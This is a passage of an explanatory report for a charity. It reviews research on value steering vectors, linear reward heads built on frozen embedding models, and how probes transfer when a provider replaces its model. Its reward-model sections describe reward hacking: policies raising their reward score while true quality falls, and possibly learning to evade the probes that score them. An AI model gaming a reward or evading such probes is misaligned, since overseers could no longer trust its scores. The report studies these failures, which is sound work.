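The researchers then steered toward each value in turn and measured the change in accuracy on the 19 others. Some vectors raise accuracy on all the values, and some values are easy to raise with any vector, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain. For example, if steering toward personal security raises accuracy on the other values by 8 points on average but on tolerance by only 3, the result for tolerance is −5 before adjusting for how easy tolerance is to raise.

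After this correction, the effects generally shrank with distance around the circle. Across the ten possible distances, the rank correlation between closeness and effect in Qwen was 0.33 to 0.83 for the four methods based on activations and 0.08 to 0.20 for the other three. In Llama, it was 0.43 to 0.99 for the activation-based methods and negative for the other three.

Abootorabi and colleagues describe this as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposing ones. But their corrected scores show only that opposing values did worse than average. Tolerance could still have risen in absolute terms, as in the example, so the uncorrected changes would be more informative for the charity. The individual measurements are also rough, because each value had about 20 test questions and a single answer therefore shifts a score by about 5 points.

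Across 14 combinations of method and model, those that matched the circle more closely also had side effects that followed it more closely (rank correlation 0.84). The gain on the target value correlated almost as strongly with how closely the side effects followed the circle (0.78). On Llama, the three methods with the best match also steered more than twice as strongly as the rest, so steering strength may explain a good part of the difference in side effects.

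### An organization's own values

Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the value vectors, which can make up most of each vector. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions. The values can therefore form a neat circle after the subtraction even when the vectors that a user adds to the model are nearly the same.

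Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, studied 21 workplace values, such as privacy, integrity and innovation. Most of their test scenarios involve several values at once. They first contrasted responses that followed all of a scenario's values with responses that violated them all. The vectors for different values had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.94, so they mostly encoded compliance in general.

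Their alternative, value-isolating activation steering (VIAS), generates two responses to the same scenario, one from a prompt that lists all the relevant values and one from a prompt that leaves out the target value. The researchers keep a pair only if a language model judges that the first response follows the target value, the second doesn't, and both follow at least half of the other values. They kept between 384 and 803 of roughly 3,000 candidate pairs per model. The average absolute value of the cosine fell to about 0.1 in Qwen and Mistral and 0.45 in Phi.

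Although each value had its own direction, the researchers could not control the values separately. They steered toward one value at a time and divided the average change in that value by the average size of the change in the others. A ratio of 1 would mean that the target changed only as much as the others. The ratios were 0.45 for Phi, −0.14 for Mistral and −0.53 for Qwen, so compliance with the target value fell in Mistral and Qwen.

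VIAS still helped the model somewhat to follow all of a scenario's values together. The table shows the percentage of 800 scenarios in which the judge found that the response followed every relevant value.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| VIAS | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Prompt and VIAS | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

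Only Phi's gain over the prompt is clearly larger than chance would produce. The steered scores are also the highest from a sweep over steering strengths, which inflates them slightly. A second judge scored all the models much more strictly but found similar gains.

The improvement probably doesn't come from control over individual values. The researchers got these scores by adding the same vector, an average over all the values, in every scenario. A version that used only the current scenario's values, with different weights, scored lower on all three models. Phi, whose vectors still overlapped the most, gained the most.

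Combining VIAS with the prompt improved most values but lowered a few, including reliability in Mistral and Phi. Steering too strongly ruined the responses. Mistral did best at a strength of 6 or 8, depending on the prompt, but its compliance fell to 36.4% at 12.

### One person's priorities

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to match advice to individual people. They took 152 varied profiles from a survey in which 959 Americans answered a 57-question test of Schwartz's values. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict. For each dilemma, software picked the two relevant values that the person ranked highest.

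The researchers compared three ways of conveying those two values. One was to name them in the prompt, along with relevant values to play down. Another was to add the two steering vectors together. The third was to fine-tune a small set of extra weights for each value (LoRA) on pairs of better and worse answers, while leaving the original weights frozen. One language model rated the values in each answer, and another rated its logic from 1 to 5. The researchers measured the match as the rank correlation between the person's values and those in the answer.

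| Condition | Match with the person | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Person's demographics in the prompt | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Two values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering and two values in the prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Fine-tuning and two values in the prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

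Steering alone did worse than the two-value prompt on both measures. Adding steering to the prompt improved the results a good deal, but adding fine-tuning improved them more, with a smaller loss in logic. Someone with open weights and enough examples would therefore do better to fine-tune, at least on this model.

The lower logic scores may partly reflect bias in the judge. Human readers gave the answers from fine-tuning and prompting 3.88, while the judge gave them 3.41. The human readers didn't rate any steered answers, so it's unclear whether the judge's 3.16 for those is too low by a similar amount.

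People who put power and achievement first got the worst match under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default tendency toward caution and care for others interferes. If so, the provider's training makes the model harder to steer toward some users' values than toward others', even when the user has full access to the weights.

Human readers also rated how strongly answers expressed particular values, with and without the two-value prompt. The prompt raised ratings for the targeted values by 0.19 on a six-point scale and barely changed the average for other values. This is encouraging for the charity, although the average could also have stayed nearly the same if neighboring values rose and opposing values fell by the same amount. The researchers didn't repeat the test with steering.

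### A separate answer for each value

Poole and Jahanbakhsh stopped at two vectors because each additional vector diluted the others and made the text less coherent. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) steers toward each value separately instead of adding vectors together. It has a pool of 31 values from Schwartz's list, moral theories and several cultural traditions. A classifier picks the six most relevant to a question, an open-weight model writes one steered comment for each, and a main model uses the comments to answer.

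Only the model that writes the comments needs open weights. In some tests the main model was ChatGPT, so a customer with only API access to the main model could steer it this way.

The researchers measured what share of a reference list of values each answer to a health dilemma covered. With LLaMA2-7B as the main model, coverage was 20.8% for the model on its own, 35.9% with VISPA, and 23.1% with Ethos, an earlier method that prompts a model to play different roles. Replacing VISPA's value vectors with random ones lowered coverage to 22.3%, so the directions mattered. VISPA had the highest coverage with five of the seven main models. Ethos did better with the two Qwen models, by 8 and 5 points.

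VISPA was less reliable at following one requested value, the task closer to the charity's aim. On each of two tests, three of the seven main models did better without a steered comment. Llama 3 8B, for example, correctly judged whether a given value supports or opposes an action 67.7% of the time without the comment and 52.6% with it.

The loss of fluency depended on how the researchers set the steering strength. VISPA normally uses the smallest push at which a probe detects the chosen value, which gave a gibberish rate of 0.7% but a repetition rate of 17%. Mean-difference vectors at preset strengths gave 12% gibberish and 15% repetition. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 14.0 without steering to 16.1 with VISPA. Writing the comments took around 40 seconds per question.

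Generating a separate answer for each value keeps the vectors from interfering with one another, but steering toward one value can still affect others within the same answer. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure whether a comment steered toward security also became less tolerant. If the classifier picks another value too, the main model can at least compare that comment with one steered toward the other value.

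### Preference or topic

A value vector might also encode topics associated with the value, such as crime for security. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested this alternative for a model's preferences, meaning the tasks it reliably picks over others. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from activations. The probe's weights are the preference vector.

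The probe's predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics missing from the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on an ordinary text embedding did worse. These results are some evidence that the probe isn't only detecting topic, but the stronger tests keep the task fixed and change what the model should prefer.

In one experiment, the researchers paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same subjects and gave Gemma a completed response to each. The probe scored the harmless tasks 4.5 points higher. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.2 points higher, while the text-embedding probe still scored the harmless tasks higher. In Qwen, the gap narrowed, but the harmless tasks still scored higher.

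Another test changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a certain subject. The task on that subject, one of 50, had the largest shift in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Together, these results make it hard to explain the vector by topic alone.

The vector also worked across characters. The evil character's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15), yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them at +0.24. That correlation is weak, but a probe that had learned only the assistant's preferences would have produced a negative one. Adding the vector to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other moved how often Gemma chose the first task from about 1% to 99%, and this worked nearly as well under six other characters. The researchers found no comparable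 effect in Qwen, and transfer also failed between the default Qwen and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

A vector that tracks preference may not represent a particular value. In open-ended answers, adding the vector seemed to make the evil character more evil, while the default assistant became more assertive but no more evil. The vector strengthened whatever the active character favored. If the charity finds a vector that makes its drafts kinder, it should retest the vector whenever it rewrites the prompt that sets the model's role.

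Gilg and colleagues also found that the probe separated true statements from false ones, although they had trained it only on choices between tasks. Models may use a partly shared direction for several kinds of "good". If so, vectors for different values would already have something in common.

### A defect or a faithful picture

Spillover may be a fault of the method. The examples for one value may also express related values, or the steering may be strong enough to disturb unrelated behavior. In that case, better examples and weaker steering would fix it. Or spillover may reflect how values occur together in human writing. People who praise tradition often praise obedience too, so a model that writes more like them will express more of both values, however well the vector isolates tradition.

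The nearly identical workplace vectors were clearly a fault, because different values shared the same pairs of responses. But VIAS removed most of the overlap in two models without producing separate control, so overlap can't be the whole cause. That failure doesn't support the faithful reading either, since a faithful vector should at least raise its own target. The best evidence for the faithful reading is that side effects tended to follow the circle, though arguments that carried several labels weaken this evidence.

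Four kinds of evidence could help to decide:

- **Examples that pull neighbors apart.** Researchers could collect texts that praise tradition and reject obedience, and texts that do the reverse. If vectors built from them no longer spill over, the fault lay in the examples.
- **Prompts with the same effect on the target.** If a prompt and a vector raise security equally and also move the other 19 values in the same proportions, the pattern belongs to the model. If only the vector moves them, it belongs to the method.
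- **The size of the shift in people.** The circle predicts an order but no amounts. Surveys can supply the amounts. If people who score one point higher on tradition score 0.3 points higher on conformity, steering that raises both by a full point exaggerates the link.
- **Models trained on different text.** Researchers could train small models on collections in which tradition and obedience go together to different degrees. Faithful spillover would change with the collection.

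The charity may not want steering toward safety to weaken tolerance, even if the circle of values predicts this. The circle describes a tendency across many people, and plenty of individuals care about both. Adding a vector for each value could fail, because vectors for opposite values partly cancel. It may work better to steer gently toward safety, ask for tolerance in the prompt, and have volunteers score the drafts for both.

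## Reward models built on another party's model

If volunteers already score drafts to check a steering vector, the charity can also use their judgments to train a reward model that scores new drafts automatically. People often find it easier to choose between two replies than to rate one, so most reward models learn from these choices.

### From choices to scores

Let *x* be a message to the charity, *y* a reply, and φ(x, y) the provider's vector for the two together. A linear head gives the reply the score

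r(x, y) = w·φ(x, y).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a linear layer on a language model's final activations as the most common reward model design. Developers usually train the language model as well, as *CRISP* (2026) did for reward models that judge cultural propriety. With a frozen model, the charity trains only the linear layer's weights, *w*.

The Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

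P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = σ(w·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]).

If one reply scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a volunteer prefers it is 73%. Fitting *w* means finding the value that makes the volunteers' choices most probable. This is logistic regression on the differences between the paired replies' vectors, so the earlier advice on training and testing probes also applies. Scores are comparable only between replies to the same message, because the volunteers never compare replies to different messages.

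If the provider's model gives both replies the same vector, their difference is zero and the formula gives 50% for every *w*, even if 95 of 100 volunteers prefer "we don't know whether the police have seen this post" to "the police have seen this post".

As with an ordinary probe, the best *w* is a weighted sum of the training examples. Here, each example is the difference between the vectors of a preferred reply and a rejected one.

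### How the base model enters twice

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It writes several replies to a message, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one common rule, which subtracts the average score of the other replies from each reply's score. If four replies score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the results are 2.67, 0, 0 and −2.67. Training therefore raises the probability of the first reply, lowers that of the last, and leaves the middle two roughly unchanged.

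A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the policy that this procedure approximates:

π_new(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x, y)) / Z.

Here π_base is the probability of the reply before training, β sets how much the reward counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a linear head, the odds of A over B become

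[π_base(A|x) / π_base(B|x)] · exp(β·w·[φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)]).

Developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same base model. For example, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a reward model that replaces the last step of the starting policy with a linear layer. The choices of the base model's provider then affect both the policy's starting probabilities and the vectors that the linear layer scores.

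Suppose the base model writes an overconfident reply nine times as often as a candid one. If the head gives the candid reply one point more and β is 2, the odds fall from 9 to 9/e², or about 1.2, so the overconfident reply is still slightly more likely. If the two replies have the same vector, the odds stay at 9 to 1 whatever the volunteers prefer.

Using a different model for the reward avoids this double dependence but can make training less effective. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B. Any decent reward model that started from the same model as the policy and had similar training prompts raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54 to about 60. Reward models that started from a different model often didn't help, even if they did very well on the benchmark. This happened even with reward models built on Meta's chat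 version of Llama 3.1, which comes from the same pretrained model as Tulu 3.

Selecting among finished drafts was less sensitive to the starting point. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The charity can therefore switch models more safely if it only ranks drafts.

### Reward models on stored embeddings

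Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, tested reward models that take only embedding vectors as input. They used a public Anthropic dataset with 40,000 prompts about helpfulness and 40,000 about harmlessness. Three open models generated ten replies to each prompt, and existing reward models replaced human annotators. The researchers deliberately corrupted the labels at rates from about 5% to 45% and trained their reward models on 500 to 10,000 pairs.

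They fitted a small neural network and a set of decision trees to stored embeddings of 2,048 numbers from Gemma 2B. For comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma 2B itself with LoRA. On harmlessness, the embedding-based models performed as well as the fine-tuned one. On helpfulness, they were as good or better when labels were few or unreliable, but the fine-tuned model overtook them as labels became more plentiful and accurate. The embedding-based models also beat a fine-tuned GPT-2, a much weaker language model, in every setting.

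With the embeddings already stored, the decision trees took 8 seconds and the neural network took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. Fine-tuning Gemma took 4,755 seconds (about 79 minutes) on a graphics card.

A charity with a thousand somewhat inconsistent labels would thus lose little by using frozen vectors. But the labels in this study came from other models, so the study didn't test how well embeddings capture distinctions that people make and those models miss. Both of the heads it tested were also nonlinear.

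### Linear heads on frozen models

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared training a linear head on a frozen model with fine-tuning the whole model. Both versions used Qwen3-VL, an open model that reads images and text, to judge which of two responses about an image was better. On 15,000 curated preference pairs, the linear head was about 50% accurate, barely better than guessing, and full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 11 points to 61.3%.

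The frozen head did as well as full fine-tuning when the researchers used a different kind of pair. They took captions from the web, changed one fact in each, such as making a red fence blue, and trained the head to prefer the original. The two captions in a pair share a style and are almost the same length, so the difference between their vectors mostly reflects the changed fact. The charity could build pairs the same way, by taking a candid draft and editing only the sentence about the police.

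The layer mattered too. Reading a middle layer instead of the last one gained 5.8 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, but an embedding API doesn't let users choose the layer.

A linear head can also outperform much larger reward models if the base model already tracks the property. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a nearly linear scorer on a model's activations to recognize correct solutions. The scorer rates each word with a weighted sum and learns how much each word should count. When it chose among 4 to 64 solutions to competition mathematics problems, 57.5% of its choices were correct on average, compared with 52.9% for the best of six ready-made reward models, and it had less than 0.005% as many parameters.

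Part of this advantage probably came from training on the same model's solutions to similar problems. However, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model on such solutions, and it reached only 51.1%. Correctness is also an easier target than the charity's values, because it has a definite answer and the model has been trained to produce correct solutions.

### Updating only the head

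A reward model can become less accurate during training because the policy starts to write replies unlike those in the original comparisons. Huang and colleagues tried to correct for this without retraining the whole reward model. They froze its language model and kept updating only the scoring head and a small attention module that reads the policy's current activations. They also tested a version that updated the head alone. The table shows how often the output of policies trained with the GRPO algorithm won in automated comparisons. The dialogue figures are corrected for length.

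| Reward model | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 29.5% | 22.7% | 75.2% |
| Head updated | 32.0% | 23.5% | 67.0% |
| Head and attention module updated | 35.6% | 25.8% | 81.0% |

Updating the head alone improved dialogue slightly but made summaries worse, probably because the updates contained no new human judgments. For each prompt, the researchers treated the highest-scoring reply as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, so the head mostly learned from its own scores. The full method used the same kind of labels but also gave the reward model new information about the policy.

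The language models in this study had gone through preference training before the researchers froze them. The results therefore provide little evidence about a new head on a general-purpose model, but they suggest that the charity should collect new labels if it wants to update its head.

### Stretching a few hundred labels

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a linear probe on 500 labeled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and trained a chat model on the result. For the chat model, they mainly used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable without a separate reward model.

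The probe was right about 57% to 62% of the time on Anthropic's dataset, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. On a cleaner dataset it reached about 75%. In four of five cases, models trained on the probe's labels still won more comparisons than models trained directly on the 500 real labels. With the largest model, they won 47% and lost 29%. Using the 500 labels to train the probe worked about as well as training directly on 1,000 to 2,500 labels. Another language model judged nearly all these comparisons, but a small test with four human annotators also favored the models trained on the probe's labels.

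Galatolo and Beloucif also looked at preferences from people in many countries, grouped by location and age. Preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average activations in the pretrained models, but the averages were much closer or nearly the same in the versions that providers had trained to follow instructions. With common preference datasets, though, instruction training usually moved the averages further apart.

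The researchers conclude that alignment erases preferences outside the mainstream. This conclusion may be too strong, because a linear head can separate groups with similar averages if the activations vary little in the relevant direction. Still, a party whose preferences differ from the provider's should test the pretrained version too, if the provider publishes it.

### Values that come with the base model

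Christian and colleagues asked whether reward models keep the values of the models they are built on. They studied ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each reward model scored words from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure concern with agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words like "success" and "freedom", and communion covers relationships, with words like "love" and "family".

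On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. Among their ten highest-scoring words overall, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

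On a second dictionary, based on moral foundations, Llama-based models scored words about authority and fairness higher on the positive prompts, and Gemma-based models scored words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the pattern was the same on the negative prompts. A model that scores loyalty words higher as both the best and the worst thing may just score them higher whatever the prompt, so the result for agency and communion is more convincing.

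The same split appeared in the language models themselves, both before and after instruction training. To compare two models directly, the researchers gave each possible one-word answer the score

½(p + q)(log q − log p),

where *p* and *q* are its probabilities in the Gemma and Llama models. The first factor stops words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

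The ten reward models had different developers and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing after the first third of training. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, the gap shrank as the data grew and closed at roughly 100,000 pairs.

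Reward models based on Qwen2.5 3B leaned toward communion even more strongly than those based on Gemma. The gap between Qwen and the other two remained after more than 100,000 pairs. The 100,000 figure is therefore a rough estimate for one pair of small models and one pair of values. A charity with 1,000 labels should expect its choice of base model to matter.

### Whether a frozen head inherits them

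Christian and colleagues trained their reward models with LoRA, which adds weights that change the activations the head scores. Applying their result to a head on a fully frozen model is therefore an inference.

A frozen head is likely to inherit at least some values from the provider's embeddings. Suppose the charity labels pairs of replies only for candor, and that each of two providers' vectors has one coordinate that tracks candor and another that tracks warmth. Candid replies differ from overconfident ones by (1, 0.3) in the first provider's vectors and by (1, −0.2) in the second's. The head's weights are a sum of such differences, so the same candor labels produce a head that rewards warmth with the first provider and one that penalizes it with the second.

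However, a new head doesn't copy the base model's word probabilities. "Love" and "freedom" almost certainly have different vectors, so a linear head could learn to prefer either one from enough pairs that contrast them. Inherited values probably matter most on questions the labels don't cover.

The closest evidence on human values comes from reward models trained with an added term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which probably keeps the activations closer to the original ones. Christian and colleagues found a striking gap between the Llama and Gemma versions even after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though they note that only a targeted experiment could show whether the added term caused it.

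Li and colleagues provide direct evidence from truly frozen models, though about response length instead of a human value. They trained heads on two sizes of Qwen3-VL with the same captions, and one head tended to score longer responses higher while the other tended to score shorter ones higher. In a benchmark category where length mostly determined the result, the head on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head on the 8-billion-parameter model 18.7%. The ordering was the same across random seeds, so the base model had affected a preference that nobody meant to teach. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues compared agency and communion across frozen models, which would test the inference directly.

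### Optimizing hard against a head

Even a reward model that ranks ordinary replies well can fail when a policy learns to maximize its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023, using a separate reference reward model in place of true quality. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes how the optimized score diverged from the reference score in their experiments, both with reinforcement learning and when picking the best of many samples. Typically, true quality improves at first and then declines while the reward model's score keeps rising.

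*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern for rewards based on written grading criteria. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score used for training climbed to 72%. The charity could easily mistake such a run for a success if it watched only the training score.

An imperfect reward doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount, which still ranks every reply correctly. Errors do harm when optimization favors the replies with the largest errors. Suppose one draft in 200 is bad but gets the top score from the charity's head. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 drafts would select such a draft about 2% of the time, but choosing from 500 would do so about 92% of the time.

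Another weakness of a linear head is that its score keeps rising as a reply's embedding moves in the direction of *w*. Volunteers may like a warm reply and dislike a gushing one, but a head that rewards warmth will score the gushing reply higher unless another coordinate distinguishes the two. If all vectors have length 1, the score has a maximum, but it may not occur at the right amount of warmth.

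Freezing the embedding model prevents one kind of reward hacking. If a head scores the policy's own activations, training can change those activations to raise the reward without improving the text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) therefore describes passing each output through a frozen copy of the original model, so that the reward depends only on the output. The policy can still learn to write text that the head scores too highly.

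Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen copy in this way to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. They trained attention probes to predict whether a correction or retraction had fixed a false claim, and used those predictions to reward the policy. The final system made 58% fewer false claims, but only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the policy itself becoming more accurate. The rest came from detecting and correcting errors as the model wrote, with the probes choosing the best of 32 attempts.

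The policy didn't appear to exploit the probes over 360 training steps. It made about as many factual claims as before (63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6) and performed about the same on standard tests. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Gemini labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, so its typical mistakes could have gone unnoticed, although the researchers checked some of its work by hand. The reward also included separate scores for readability and relevance. Prasad and colleagues accept that the policy might still learn to evade the probes with longer training.

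Two common remedies help only partly. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence, but each round helps less. The other remedy is to average several reward models. Sun and colleagues got better results by averaging ten heads on the same embeddings, especially when labels were unreliable. But if the embeddings don't distinguish two replies, all ten heads score them equally.

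A reward model's benchmark score is also a poor guide to which of several similar heads will work best. Li and colleagues trained two heads on different halves of the most and least visually obvious caption changes. Their benchmark accuracies were 59.7% and 60.3%, but the heads differed by 6.4 points at detecting false descriptions. When heads picked the best of 16 outputs, benchmark accuracy didn't predict how much a head helped. *RewardBench 2* found its strong correlation across many more models with a much wider range of quality, so a benchmark may still be useful for ruling out bad ones.

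In Li and colleagues' tests, training the head on the policy's own mistakes helped most. They had the policy write several captions for each picture, used software to find those that mentioned objects not in the picture, and trained the head to prefer the accurate ones. Choosing captions with this head reduced the share that mentioned a missing object by 5.1 percentage points, even though this head scored lower on a standard benchmark than the heads trained on edited captions. The charity should likewise have its volunteers compare drafts from the model it uses, and collect new comparisons as training changes that model's writing.

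## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the model

A probe is a list of weights for one model's coordinates. If the provider replaces the model, those weights may no longer measure anything useful, even if the new model is better at everything the charity needs. The same is true of an erasure formula, a steering vector and a reward head.

### Why a new model has different coordinates

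Training an embedding model usually means adjusting similarities, so the training loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products. Turning the whole space leaves every dot product unchanged. For any rotation *Q*,

(Qx)·(Qy) = x·y.

A model that outputs *f*(*x*) and one that outputs *Q f*(*x*) have exactly the same loss, so the loss does not favor the old coordinates when a provider retrains from a new random start.

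To see the effect in two dimensions, suppose the charity's probe scores a post by its first coordinate and the new model rotates every vector by 90 degrees.

| | Old vector | Old probe's score | New vector | Old probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing post | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Condemning post | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.6 |

The similarity of the two posts is −0.28 in both models, so a search engine would work as before. But the old probe can no longer separate the posts. A probe that used the second coordinate would separate them perfectly.

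In an embedding with 1,536 coordinates, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. A probe trained on the old model will therefore do little better than guessing on a new model that the provider trained independently.

If the new model's embeddings are only a rotation of the old ones, a probe retrained on the same labeled posts with the same penalty gives every post its previous score, because logistic regression scores depend on the vectors only through their similarities. Real replacements also change which posts are similar, because they use new training data or a new architecture. The charity therefore has to test the probe after retraining it.

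After a customer switches models, its software may produce wrong results without reporting an error. According to Google's *Embeddings*, the vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, and customers who switch must embed all their data again. But both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a probe built for one accepts vectors from the other without an error. The newer model, gemini-embedding-2, also combines a list of texts sent directly in one request into a single vector, while the older one returns a vector for each text. A charity that sends posts in batches and changes only the model's name could get one score for a whole batch.

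### Successors of the same base model

Providers often make a new model by training an old one further. The new model then starts with the old one's coordinates, and the extra training may move them a little or a lot.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (October 2026) measured this in four base models with two successors each. One successor was the developer's own instruction-tuned version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model.

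The probes detected harmful requests and were trained on prompts from XSTest, a collection of 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts that mostly use the same words. The study tested each probe only on kinds of prompts that were missing from its training data. It also measured how far the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts had rotated in each successor. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs.

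| Base model | Successor | Turn | Probe on base model | Same probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
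| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A new probe did better than the old one in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so anyone who still has their labels gains a little by retraining.

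A turn of this size lowers AUROC only slightly. If the two classes form round, normally distributed clouds, turning the probe's direction by θ multiplies the distance between their averages along that direction by cos θ. If a new probe would have an AUROC of 0.93, an old probe 30 degrees away would have 0.90, one 60 degrees away 0.77, and one 90 degrees away 0.50.

In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, even more than the 82% to 86% that this rule predicts from the angles. Part of the turn was probably along directions that don't affect the probes. The angle was also a poor guide to which probes would degrade, so it is better to test a probe on the successor than to compare directions.

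Distillation rotated the harmfulness direction about as much as it rotated 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". A probe for endorsement might therefore still work after this kind of training too, though nobody has tested that.

A probe's false alarm rate can change even when its AUROC is stable. The study also tested the probes on prompts from OR-Bench, including 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these benign prompts in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled models. Their AUROC on the OR-Bench prompts changed by only −0.015 to +0.042, so they ranked the prompts about as well as before, but the benign prompts' scores had evidently risen past the threshold. If the charity reuses a probe on a successor model, it should reset the threshold using labeled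 posts from the new model.

A probe that transfers successfully works only about as well as it did before, and these probes weren't especially good on OR-Bench even in the base models. Their AUROC there was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that saw only the text. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

All four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and a single distillation recipe produced all the reasoning models. In a preliminary run with successors trained only by reinforcement learning, the activations barely changed (cosines of at least 0.9998), so the run couldn't test whether probes still work after activations change.

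API customers often don't know whether a new embedding model was derived from the old one, but providers sometimes keep the same embedding space. When Google replaced an experimental model with gemini-embedding-001, *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API* (Choi, 2025) told the experimental model's users that they didn't need to embed their content again. In November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google began sending requests for the preview of gemini-embedding-2 to the final version, which uses the same space.

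### Translating between unrelated models

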